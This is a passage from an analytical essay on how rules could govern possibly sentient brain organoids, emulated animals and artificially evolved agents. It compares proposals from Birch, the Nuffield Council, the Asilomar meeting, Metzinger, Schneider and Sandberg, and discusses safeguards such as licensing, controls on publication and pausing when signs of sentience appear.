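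The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found gaps in other countries' rules too. In the United States, organoids made from reprogrammed cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and the conditions attached to federal grants don't bind privately funded laboratories. Germany restricts embryonic stem cell research to lines created before May 2007, but this restriction doesn't apply to reprogrammed cells. In April 2025, China issued what seem to be the first ethics guidelines specifically for organoids. Under these guidelines, researchers should monitor neural organoids for signs of emerging consciousness using several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. But the guidelines set no numerical thresholds, so researchers could make all the recordings and still not know which results should concern them.

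The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the guidelines that come closest to a worldwide standard. The current version, ISSCR (2025), revised only the sections on embryo models, so the passages on organoids date from 2021. In them, the society finds no evidence that organoids raise concerns about "consciousness or pain perception", but tells researchers to watch for new ethical issues as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together.

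This warning does not lead to extra review. The ISSCR places organoids in culture in its lowest category, 1A, which is exempt from specialised ethical oversight once the laboratory's ordinary committees have assessed the work. It treats embryo models more strictly. Before the 2025 update, an ISSCR working group recommended appropriate review for every three-dimensional embryo model. Under that recommendation, a model of a very early embryo with no nervous system would get a review that a large, mature brain organoid might not.

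The guidelines are not law, but many funders require or encourage researchers to follow them, and journals check that papers comply.

### Bans and licences for organoids that might feel

Birch proposes two ways to regulate organoids that are sentience candidates, such as any that satisfy his brainstem rule. One is a targeted ban, temporary or indefinite, on creating that type of organoid. The other is a licensing system modelled on the 1986 Act. People who would draw the line for candidacy elsewhere could still accept either proposal. Birch expects different organoids to need different rules.

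He argues that a targeted ban would be less drastic than it sounds, because scientists can learn a great deal from simpler neural organoids, or from organoids that model the kidney or gut. He compares the ban to the limits on embryo research, which many people support on ethical grounds even though scientists could learn much from older embryos. He thinks a ban on all organoid research would be excessive, partly because organoids could spare animals by replacing them in research.

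Under a licensing system, researchers would have to persuade an ethics board that the expected benefits justified the possible suffering. They would also have to follow the "three Rs" of animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine the methods to cause less harm. Suppose that a laboratory wants to test an epilepsy drug on human cortical organoids connected to the living brainstem of a mouse, a preparation that Birch has imagined but nobody has reported making. A board applying his proposal might ask:

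- **Does the study need a sentience candidate?** If the drug acts only on cortical neurons, an organoid without a brainstem may be enough. For Birch, this would be a form of replacement. It would not work if the researchers wanted to know how arousal from the brainstem affects seizures.
- **What would they use instead?** The alternative might be live mice with epilepsy, which are more likely to suffer.
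- **How many preparations do they need, and for how long?** A few short recordings might answer the question as well as months of seizures would.
- **How will they limit possible suffering?** They could leave out tissue that detects damage, or give an anaesthetic. The board would have to judge the effect from recordings, because the preparation could not show distress in its behaviour.
- **How many animals does the organoid work itself use?** Each preparation needs a mouse's brainstem. Many laboratories also grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel derived from mouse tumours. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that one mouse supplies enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so growing 1,000 organoids would take roughly 5 to 16 mice.
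- **Is the knowledge worth the remaining risk?** The board could use the PARC tests to check whether the safeguards were proportionate before answering.

Birch would like the same boards to review animal and organoid research, so that they can see when one might replace the other. The boards would need more money and a wider range of experts.

One objection is that human tissue does not belong under animal law, because it is neither an animal nor a complete organism. Birch sees this mainly as a problem of wording, since Parliament could rename the 1986 Act or pass a separate law modelled on it. But someone who thinks human origin matters morally may still find the Act's rules too permissive for human tissue, because they allow researchers to cause pain if the expected benefits are large enough. Birch could reply that an organoid's capacity to suffer matters more than the species its cells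 came from, so a human organoid that feels no more than a mouse does not need stronger protection than a mouse.

Comparing organoids with other animals is more awkward for Birch's proposal. The 1986 Act does not cover crabs or insects, although he considers them sentience candidates. If Parliament added organoids and changed nothing else, a brainstem organoid would have more legal protection in a laboratory than a crab, even though there is much more evidence that crabs are sentient. This is a reason to extend the Act to crabs and insects too, rather than to leave organoids out.

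Birch also argues that relying on bans alone would be inconsistent. Society lets scientists experiment on mice, which almost everyone agrees are sentient. Banning a possibly sentient organoid that could replace some of those mice might lead scientists to go back to using mice, which would probably increase suffering. If they switched to simpler organoids instead, the ban would remove a risk with little downside. A ban therefore makes most sense where a simpler organoid can answer the same question, and licensing makes most sense where the only realistic alternative is a live animal.

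### The call in Science and the Asilomar conference

In November 2025, 17 neuroscientists, ethicists, lawyers and others, including Pașca and Arlotta, called in the journal *Science* for a "continuing international process" to monitor the field for ethically significant developments, including any that bear on sentience, and respond with up-to-date guidance. They argued that the research crosses borders and moves too fast for occasional reviews. Their proposal is not binding, and it does not call for limits on particular experiments.

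The same month, Pașca and the law professor Hank Greely brought together 70 people at Asilomar in California, where scientists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. The Dana Foundation and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute at Stanford funded the meeting. The foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) summarises it, and the institute hosts the full report under the same title.

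The participants thought existing organoids were unlikely to be sentient. One of their reasons was that organoids lack connections between the thalamus and the cortex, which many scientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals. This reason was already doubtful for assembloids, because Pașca's own model of the pain pathway joins thalamic tissue to cortical tissue. Their other reasons were that organoids in a dish have no senses, no way to move and no internal environment to regulate, which is true of most preparations but not all.

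Some participants wanted to start monitoring before anyone had firm evidence of sentience. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience, and watching for lasting rhythmic activity, responses to stimuli and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. They also proposed "review triggers", combinations of size, complexity and function that would require an ethical review instead of a simple report.

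They did not say what those combinations should be, and vague triggers would not help much. Muotri's cortical organoids have produced complex rhythms, and organoids with the beginnings of eyes respond to light, but neither is good evidence of feeling. Size is easier to measure. In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, Greely gives organoids' small size as one reason scientists think pain is unlikely. But the number of neurons is a poor guide to sentience, so a size limit would need to be combined with evidence about how the tissue is organised.

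Most working groups at the conference preferred guidance to binding rules. They suggested that journals could ask for proof of ethical review and funders could make compliance a condition of grants. An advisory body might recommend regulation if guidance failed. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's report warns against banning research because of speculation, but adds that nobody can be confident that worrying capacities will never emerge.

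It proposes spending two to three years drafting guidelines and setting up a system to monitor the field. It leaves where to set the thresholds for sentience to a separate academic discussion, and says the guidelines should not normally wait for that discussion. The first guidelines could therefore appear without a threshold.

### The Nuffield report and the UK alliance

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its report, with nine recommendations, in May 2026. The Council considers present organoids too simple to be sentient and thinks a new law would be premature, but it says existing law will not be enough if organoids begin to show evidence of emerging sentience. It wants the government to work out in advance how to regulate new biotechnologies, because passing a law takes so long.

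In the meantime, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends guidance for ethics committees on when an organoid might be a sentience candidate. Committees would consider the tissue itself, including whether its complexity is comparable to that of a protected animal. They would also consider what researchers do with it, such as connecting it to a computer or implanting it in an animal embryo. The aim of the research could matter too, such as reproducing responses to pain or improving an animal's mental abilities.

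Considering a project's aim usefully supplements the brainstem rule, because a committee can do it before anyone grows the tissue. Pașca's model of the pain pathway has no working brainstem, so it does not meet that rule's criterion. It might still get extra scrutiny under the Nuffield proposal because its purpose is to reproduce part of how the body processes pain. Reviewers might well conclude that the present version is harmless, since it lacks the pathway most closely tied to the unpleasantness of pain, but the researchers would then have to explain what they planned to add next.

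The Nuffield Council on Bioethics calls this extra review "mandatory", but guidance cannot make it mandatory unless institutions or funders require it. Even then, it would cover companies only if they agreed, and some have no ethics committee. The Council also says that signs of possible sentience should lead to closer scrutiny and not be taken to mean that the work is unethical or must stop.

Another of the Council's recommendations is that every university and company log its organoid projects and update the record when unexpected findings change the plan. This is simpler and may prove more important, because nobody knows how much organoid research is going on in Britain, where institutions don't have to record it. The Council also wants the Home Office to revise its guidance on human material in animals. That revision could have more practical force than the other recommendations, since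 the Home Office licenses animal research, but it would apply only to transplants.

In October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics began to act on its main recommendation. Its *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* announces a group that will write best practice guidance. The group includes the Human Tissue Authority and the government unit that licenses animal research. The guidance is likely to cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of what sentience means for organoids. The alliance has yet to decide what should trigger further review. Having regulators as members will not make the guidance binding, because the Human Tissue Authority has no power over organoids and the animal research unit has power only once the tissue is in a protected animal.

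### Whether sentience distracts from other problems

In *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of consciousness is too speculative to dominate the ethics of this research. They blame its prominence on hype, vivid ideas such as a conscious "mini-brain", and worries carried over from debates about AI. They fear that regulators will spend scarce time on imaginary harms, or restrict useful research to prevent them. They would rather strengthen protection for animals that are clearly sentient.

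They sort the risks of combining organoids with AI into "observed", "plausible" and "possible". The observed risks include mixed-up cell lines, tumours from transplanted stem cells, biased algorithms and doctors who rely too much on software. Consciousness is the only risk they class as "possible", meaning that people have speculated about it but there is no evidence for or against it. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because they count a risk as observed if it has occurred in related areas of medicine or AI, even if it hasn't occurred with organoids. By that standard, evidence about what a working midbrain does in animals and people should carry some weight too.

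Their best argument concerns brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients. This tissue can be larger and more mature than any organoid, and may have changed as the patient formed memories, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. This is a good reason not to worry much about today's cortical organoids, and Birch reasons in a similar way about samples of cortex. But the argument does not apply to an organoid with a working brainstem, because surgical samples of cortex don't have one.

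Harris and colleagues also accept that concerns about consciousness would justify action if several independent signs of morally relevant capacities appeared together. Someone would have to look for those signs, so their position is compatible with the monitoring that the Asilomar participants proposed. They disagree more with Birch, who thinks regulation should be discussed before there is such evidence.

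The media give consciousness more attention than other issues. *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* (Presley, Samsa and Dubljević, 2022) found that 61% of the articles in its sample discussed consciousness, while only about 5% discussed who owns the tissue. Exaggeration can hurt patients as well as mislead the public. Participants at Asilomar feared that clinics would sell unproven "organoid therapies" to desperate families, as other clinics have done with stem cells.

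Correcting hype can also go too far. *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* (2023) gives the example of a group of scientists and ethicists who argued in October 2022 that a blood supply alone did not justify new rules for transplanting human organoids into animals. They said regulators should concentrate on existing animal welfare standards rather than "human-like" consciousness. Six days earlier, Pașca's group had reported that human organoids could become a working part of a rat's brain. This result suggested that the animals' welfare might need to be reassessed, even though it did not show humanlike consciousness.

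Donor consent is a more immediate problem, and addressing it does not require a theory of consciousness. Most donors give broad consent to future research, because stem cell lines can last indefinitely and nobody can list every use in advance. Someone who gave a skin sample years ago probably did not expect it to become brain tissue in a mouse or part of a computer. In an American study that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites, some people felt that donors kept a metaphysical connection to organoids grown from their cells. Withdrawing consent may also have no practical effect once a laboratory has turned a donor's cells into a stem cell line.

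Researchers could offer donors a menu of permitted uses, called tiered consent, or contact them again when new uses arise, called dynamic consent. China's guidelines recommend dynamic consent when research changes direction unexpectedly. Dynamic consent is expensive, and some donors don't want to hear from researchers again. In a 2017 British consultation, some participants said that such schemes might put them off donating. Most participants in a European study, however, wanted some limits on broad consent. The Asilomar participants did not agree on the best approach. The Nuffield Council recommends that consent forms mention brain organoids whenever researchers can realistically foresee using the cells to make them. It also wants British tissue banks to refuse requests from abroad if the planned research would be illegal or breach accepted ethical standards in Britain.

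These changes are worth making whether or not organoids can ever feel. But consent protects only the donor. If an organoid could suffer, the donor's signature would not make its suffering acceptable, any more than an owner's permission justifies cruelty to a dog. The possibility of sentience also matters for consent itself, because donors might want to know about it before agreeing.

### What would oblige a laboratory to stop

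To protect a possibly sentient organoid, a rule would have to specify what researchers must do when they observe a worrying change. The table compares the guidelines and proposals on this point.

| Guidelines or proposal | What would lead to further review | Would it bind laboratories? | What would oblige a laboratory to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines | No specified change in an organoid in a dish | Only through funders, journals and institutions | No specified change |
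| Birch's targeted ban | Evidence that a type of organoid is a sentience candidate | Yes, if it became law | The same evidence would stop it creating more of that type |
| Birch's licensing system | Evidence that an organoid is a sentience candidate | Yes, if it became law | Having no licence, or breaking its conditions |
| The call in *Science* | Ethically significant developments | No | It asks for oversight, not a stopping rule |
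| Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's Asilomar report | Combinations of size, complexity and function, still undefined | Only through funders, journals and institutions | No specified change in a dish. For animals with transplants, it suggests deciding which signs of distress should end an experiment |
| Nuffield Council on Bioethics report | Signs of possible sentience, or research methods or aims that raise concern | Only if institutions or funders required it | None. Warning signs lead to scrutiny, not a halt |
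| UK alliance | Not yet decided | No, its guidance would be advisory | Not yet decided |
| Harris and colleagues | Several independent signs of morally relevant capacities | No | No specified change |

In Britain, then, no law would require researchers to stop an experiment because an organoid in a dish showed signs of possible sentience. Birch's proposed ban comes closest to such a rule, but it would apply to creating organoids and would not settle what to do with one that already existed. Stopping the experiment and leaving the organoid in an incubator would not end any suffering, because the tissue would still be alive. The researchers would have to decide whether to anaesthetise it, keep it alive under better conditions or destroy it.

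Approval at the start of a project is also a poor safeguard for tissue that may change for years afterwards. Without waiting for a new law, a funder could require laboratories to name in advance the observations that would make them pause. For an organoid with brainstem tissue, the trigger might be the brainstem tissue starting to switch the cortex between slow waves and wake-like activity. The laboratory would then suspend any stimulation, quiet the tissue with an anaesthetic if possible, and wait for an outside committee to decide whether the work could continue. This would answer much of the worry about premature bans, because research would go ahead as normal until somebody observed the change.

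## Rules and proposals for emulations and artificial evolution

A British laboratory needs a licence to record from the brain of a living mouse. If it used the recordings to build an emulation of the mouse, no animal welfare law would restrict what it did to the emulation.

Ministers can extend the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 to more invertebrates by order, so they could protect real fruit flies without a new Act. They probably could not add an emulated fly, because the Act defines an invertebrate as a kind of animal. Under the Act, an animal also counts as alive until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed, which makes little sense for a program that someone can delete and restore from a backup.

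The Animal Sentience Committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* shows that other British laws define "animal" differently. None of the definitions covers software.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) protects the same groups as the 1986 Act, live vertebrates and cephalopods. Its final goal is to replace all scientific procedures on live animals, and it requires researchers to look for alternatives first. If regulators accepted an emulated mouse as an alternative, the law would push researchers to replace a legally protected animal with a sentience candidate that has no legal protection.

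Research ethics committees do not provide this protection either. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes the philosopher John Basl's observation that research on artificial consciousness, unlike research on animals, has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. A university could ask its animal ethics committee to review work on an emulation, but these laws do not require this. Evolved agents are even further outside existing law, because they are not copies of any species.

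### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that people should not risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. In his view, artificial suffering could be vast and irreversible, and nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering. Researchers would work on such theories during the ban, which could end early or continue past 2050 depending on what they learned. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics from 2018 to 2020, and grew frustrated when others dismissed long-term risks as science fiction.

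Metzinger describes the danger as a second "explosion" of suffering. The first was biological evolution, which produced many animals that could suffer because natural selection favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make life pleasant. The comparison fits artificial evolution better than any other kind of software, because artificial evolution deliberately repeats the process.

Birch thinks the moratorium deserves serious discussion and would probably be the safest option. He asks whether we would halt the breeding of very fast-growing chickens if we could go back to the 1950s. But he sees a problem with the word "knowingly" in Metzinger's wording. A drunk driver who sincerely believes he is driving safely is still reckless, and most people who evolve virtual agents sincerely believe there is nothing to worry about. The word would exempt them and stop the few who had taken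 the possibility of sentience seriously, which gives researchers a reason not to investigate it. Without the word, the ban would cover all research that actually risks creating sentience, and nobody knows which research that is.

Metzinger also acknowledges that the research needed to understand suffering might itself produce the first artificial suffering. Emulating a fly, for instance, could be one of the best ways to find out which mechanisms matter, but a strict ban would forbid it.

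### Equal protection

Susan Schneider and Anders Sandberg would instead give software the protection that animals already have. Schneider proposes that developers of sophisticated, general-purpose AI keep testing it for consciousness. If a system is conscious, or there is some reason to think it is, she proposes giving it the same legal protection as other sentient beings.

The main obstacle is the lack of a suitable test. Schneider and Edwin Turner designed a test that asks a system about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences, which they expect a conscious being to grasp more easily. An emulated mouse could not answer the questions. Birch also doubts that there will ever be a definitive test, so he expects nearly every real case to fall under Schneider's provision for uncertain cases.

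Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, which Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* describes as treating an emulation like the animal it copies "absent countervailing evidence". Sandberg's examples of such evidence were electrical activity unlike the real animal's, or activity resembling an epileptic seizure. The activity in current fly models would count as countervailing evidence. The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model are silent until something stimulates them, and the main cells of the mushroom body in Minnick and colleagues' model fire when they should be quiet.

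Sandberg's principle therefore leads to the same conclusion as Birch's argument about today's models, but it puts the burden of proof on the laboratory. The difference would matter for an early mouse emulation too faulty to move properly. Birch's argument would not apply because the emulation would show few behavioural markers, while Sandberg would presume that it could suffer unless its activity looked wrong. This presumption is an advantage because early versions may be the most likely to be in constant distress, but the advantage is limited because the same faults might also make their activity look wrong.

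Birch warns that giving an emulation the same protection as the original animal can leave it poorly protected. A British laboratory can do almost anything to a living fly without a licence, so an emulated fly with the same protection would have almost none. Chomanski makes a similar point about the United States, where the Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. An evolved agent also has no original animal to compare it with.

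### The run-ahead principle and a code of practice

Birch starts from the run-ahead principle, that regulation should go further than the risks of current technology would justify and also account for credible future risks. He worries that the first artificial sentience candidate might appear suddenly, before society has discussed what to do about it.

Artificial evolution gives outsiders much less warning than brain emulation does. Mapping a brain takes years and costs a great deal, so outsiders can see a mouse emulation coming. An evolutionary run that starts with simple agents could in principle produce something quite different by the next morning, so rules agreed in advance are more valuable there.

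The principle does not specify how strict the rules should be. Birch suggests a licensing scheme for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing one if none existed. He tentatively lists four elements:

1. The researchers write a rationale that explains how the possible benefits, such as replacing animal experiments, might balance the risks.
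2. An independent panel evaluates the rationale.
3. The researchers immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal, so that others can assess it.
4. They disclose what work they are doing, and how many artificial sentience candidates of which types it produces.

Technology companies tend to resist this much openness. Birch replies that animal researchers already have to justify their work to independent panels, whose members keep commercial information confidential.

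The EU directive contains close equivalents of most elements on Birch's list, including independent evaluation, public summaries of projects and records of the number of animals. It also sets an upper limit on pain and provides for humane endpoints in place of death where possible and for inspections, some without warning. Birch's list has no such limits, so a panel could refuse a project, but the code itself would not rule out any treatment of an emulated mouse, however severe. The code would be stronger with a ceiling on severity and a rule about when to stop a run.

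| Proposal | Emulated mouse | Emulated fly | Evolved agents with several markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | Banned until 2050 if the researchers know it might be conscious | The same | The same |
| Schneider | Regular tests, and a mouse's legal protection | Regular tests, but a fly's protection is close to none | Regular tests, but no species sets the level of protection |
| Sandberg | The moral claims of a mouse, unless evidence shows that the copy is too different | The moral claims of a fly, on the same condition | No answer, because there is no original |
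| Birch | Licence and code | Licence and code | Licence and code |

### Which projects a rule should cover

Birch considers limiting a moratorium to research with a visible route to creating a sentience candidate. It would cover neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals that are themselves sentience candidates, the artificial evolution of nervous systems, and programs built to meet the minimum conditions of some theory of consciousness, such as a bare global workspace. Bernard and colleagues' hunting robots, with 59 neurons each, would be covered, but large language models, which have caused most of the public debate and which Birch classes as investigation priorities, would not. A rule broad enough to include them would cover nearly the whole AI industry.

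The same choice arises for licensing. Birch argues that a wide rule is more acceptable when it demands less. He thinks banning all AI research would sacrifice enormous benefits, but he is not sure anything of value would be lost if the entire industry signed an enforceable code.

This is only partly convincing. Signing a code takes little effort, but the code requires an independent panel to evaluate each rationale. If every AI project needed one, the panels would soon have a long backlog or start approving applications without reading them properly. A code lenient enough for everyone might be too lenient for someone who plans to injure an emulated mouse 1,000 times. Without a test for sentience, a company can also honestly say that it doesn't see even a small risk.

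A graded scheme would avoid much of this. The EU directive already allows a single authorisation for some groups of similar projects, and simpler evaluation for routine ones. Similarly, all researchers could file a short declaration, with only some projects going to a panel. An emulation could go to the panel if the copied animal is a sentience candidate and the model can learn or detect damage. For artificial evolution, the decision would have to depend on the design of the run, because nobody knows beforehand what will evolve. It would be reasonable to review runs that combine large recurrent networks, learning within a lifetime and the possibility of injury. The hunting robots have none of these, so a declaration would be enough for them.

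The odd scope of the narrow rule may also matter less than Birch suggests. Britain has one law for animal experiments and others for farms, and few people think the first is defective because it leaves out farmed pigs. The gaming problem is severe for language models and much less so for emulations, so evidence about the two needs different handling. Separate rules seem more promising than a single rule that fits neither well.

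### When anyone can run a fly

Licensing also depends on knowing whom to license, and anyone can download the male fly's connectome for free. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) points to hundreds of demonstrations made by 26 September 2026, just over three weeks after the connectome's release. One puts a fly on a Mac desktop. In another, the fly plays Super Mario 64. Users must supply their own copy of the game, and Webb remarks on the irony that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. Mineault reports that other people launched joke cryptocurrencies and turned the fly into a day trader.

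None of these flies is a sentience candidate, so the absence of licences has probably harmed nobody. But suppose a team later completes a fly emulation that is a candidate. The team follows Birch's code fully, runs only a few copies, reports every marker, and then posts the program online with its paper, as good scientific practice recommends. Within a day, thousands of people could be running it for any purpose. Birch's scheme applies to companies, and extending it to individuals would achieve little unless officials could inspect home computers.

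Chomanski argues that whether it is acceptable to create such a vulnerable being depends largely on how other people will use their power over it. Releasing an emulation gives that power to everyone, including the few who enjoy cruelty.

Governments and research institutions could try to control four things:

| Control | Effect for flies | Effect for mice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: people need approval to download a brain map | Too late, since anyone can already have a copy | Possible, because no complete map exists yet | Most people who use brain maps never build an emulation |
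| Computing: providers check or refuse large simulations | Very little, since simple fly models run on home computers | Useful for some years, because an emulation would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory | Much ordinary research needs as much computing |
| Publication: authors share results but hold back the complete working model | Possible for a future emulation | Possible | Other scientists cannot easily check the work |
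| Purpose: the law forbids cruel or trivial uses, whoever runs the model | Reaches home users, but is hard to enforce | The same | Officials have to judge people's reasons |

Controlling publication looks the most useful for emulations, because release is the step that nobody can undo. This seems compatible with Birch's call for transparency, since a team can publish what an emulation did without publishing the emulation itself. Other laboratories could check the results on the team's computers or receive a copy under the same licence.

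Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), however, tentatively favour open methods and open-source software for brain emulation. They conclude that open research would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. Security is hard to ensure when an emulated animal runs on thousands of home computers, because their owners control both the animal and the security.

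Purpose is the only one of the four controls that resembles ordinary cruelty law, which applies to a dog's owner as well as to a laboratory. Under the EU directive, animal experiments should be restricted to areas that may ultimately benefit health or the environment. That standard would rule out using an emulated sentience candidate to play video games. To aid enforcement, Chomanski suggests letting third parties sue people who abuse emulations and keep part of the damages. He concedes that this would give the third parties a financial interest in abuse taking place. He also warns that outright bans could push the work into black markets run by unscrupulous people.

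Controls on data would not restrict artificial evolution, which needs no brain map, and controls on computing would restrict it little, since Bejjani and colleagues ran a world of more than 60,000 simple agents on a single chip. The rules of universities, funders and journals are probably the most practical place to start, even though they would not cover hobbyists.

### Removing the pain or removing the signs

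Engineers can make changes to a simulated animal that vets can't make to a living one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

Such measures can remove pain, as an anaesthetic does, or merely hide it, as the muscle relaxant did in the newborns' operations. Deleting the neurons that detect damage removes one common cause of suffering, because an injury no longer sends a signal to the brain. Disconnecting the neurons that produce wound-tending makes the emulation look calmer, but it may still feel just as bad. If a rule accepted "no signs of pain" as proof of safety, engineers would get the same credit for either change.

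Even deleting the damage detectors might not prevent all suffering. Ars Technica notes that pain is not the only way to suffer, and an emulated mouse might still be hungry, frightened or bored. A wiring error deeper in the brain could also cause pain without any injury. Deleting the detectors also makes the emulation harder to assess, because most of the criteria for pain involve a response to damage, and the mouse would fail those tests whatever it felt. Researchers could partly solve this by testing for other feelings, for example by checking whether the emulation interprets ambiguous signals pessimistically.

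Metzinger's more ambitious approach is to prevent suffering by blocking any one of four conditions that he thinks are all necessary for it. These include consciousness and a conscious model of oneself, without which suffering would not feel like one's own. His claim would be very useful if true, but someone who traces feeling to the midbrain may doubt that a simple animal needs much of a self-model to suffer. Nobody knows how to remove a self-model from a mouse's brain either, and doing so might stop the mouse from behaving normally.

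Pain also has a function, which may make people reluctant to remove it. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether a machine could keep the function without the suffering, and raises doubts about this possibility. Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive if it makes systems learn faster. In artificial evolution, the simplest safeguard is to select agents without injuring them, where the research question allows it.

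Limits on copies and running time are simpler, and they reduce the possible harm without disguising it. A time limit should count simulated time, not clock time, because emulations can run faster than the animal they copy. For artificial evolution, the limit should also cover the total number of agents. Researchers would lose little evidence. They might miss a marker that appears only after long experience, but they could apply for an extension if they had a reason to expect such a marker.

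A program that logs markers of possible sentience could pause automatically when they appear, since logging alone doesn't reduce the risk. For example, a run could pause once agents started to avoid places where they had been injured, and stay paused until someone checked it. This would remove much of the danger of leaving evolution running overnight.

But if a marker brings delay and paperwork, developers have a reason to remove it, which would be the gaming problem in reverse. Birch reports that some AI companies instructed their language models to describe themselves as non-sentient, which is a precedent of sorts. Logs should therefore cover the activity of internal mechanisms as well as behaviour, and include every change that makes a marker disappear. Researchers should also save full recordings, so that an outside panel can check what happened without rerunning the experiment and repeating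 any suffering in it.

Pausing is the one safeguard that clearly works better for software than for an organoid, because a paused program does nothing, so any suffering stops at once. Researchers can then take their time deciding whether to repair, restart or delete it. The decision would be much harder for a human emulation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's worry that, if it is wrong to switch off a damaged human emulation, laboratories could end up caring for large numbers of incurable "patients".

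### The animals that emulations might spare

Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animal nervous systems, so a ban would cost the economy far less than a ban on language models. The greater loss would be to science, because researchers could manipulate an emulation more precisely than any living brain, and much of what they learned might apply to medicine.

The largest ethical loss would be the chance to replace laboratory animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect emulation as "the ideal lab animal". In the invented figures used earlier, a mouse is 90% likely to be sentient and its emulation 18%. If both would suffer equally when sentient, replacing one living mouse with one emulation cuts expected suffering by four-fifths, but running more than five emulations for each mouse spared increases it. Copying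 an emulation costs almost nothing, so a laboratory could pass that number without noticing, and emulation would need a limit on copies to be a genuine replacement.

The benefit is also years away. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and building the emulation would require recordings from many living mice. An emulation of only the brain would not replace a test of whether a drug damages the liver. A ban on emulated mice might therefore mean that few additional animals are used in experiments over the next several years, but a ban on emulated flies would delay the work that a mouse emulation depends on. Licensing emulated flies and postponing the decision about mice would keep most of the benefit.

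### Cruelty to something that feels nothing

The fly videos of September 2026 made some people uncomfortable. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious.

Webb agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the lack of respect troubles him. He doesn't object to the experiments continuing, and points out that scientists have bred and killed countless real flies. But the connectome comes from a living animal, and one day a connectome might come from a cat or a human baby. Software descended from today's simulations might also be sentient, and people who have always treated simulations as toys may go on doing so. He would like people to start practising respect and gratitude in small ways.

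Live Science quotes Sandberg as writing that someone who pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on "the same cruel impulse" as someone who pinches a real one. Immanuel Kant similarly argued that kicking a dog is wrong because of what it does to the kicker's character, although he did not think animals mattered in themselves. On this view, tormenting a simulation for fun can be wrong even if the simulation feels nothing.

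The argument is a poor guide to which systems need protection, because it depends on what people think they are doing rather than on what the system can feel. By this argument, someone who enjoyed hurting the robotic patient at Imperial College, which feels nothing, would be acting wrongly, but a researcher who left a sentient emulation in agony, unaware of its pain because it had no body to writhe with, would not. The argument could also extend to much ordinary video gaming, which few people would want to outlaw.

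The argument is stronger as a reason for better habits. Birch fears that people will keep treating such systems as toys long after they have become sentient, and that nobody will be able to say when this stopped being harmless. Laboratories and online communities could refuse to host simulations made to be tormented. They would lose almost nothing by refusing, and no law would be needed.
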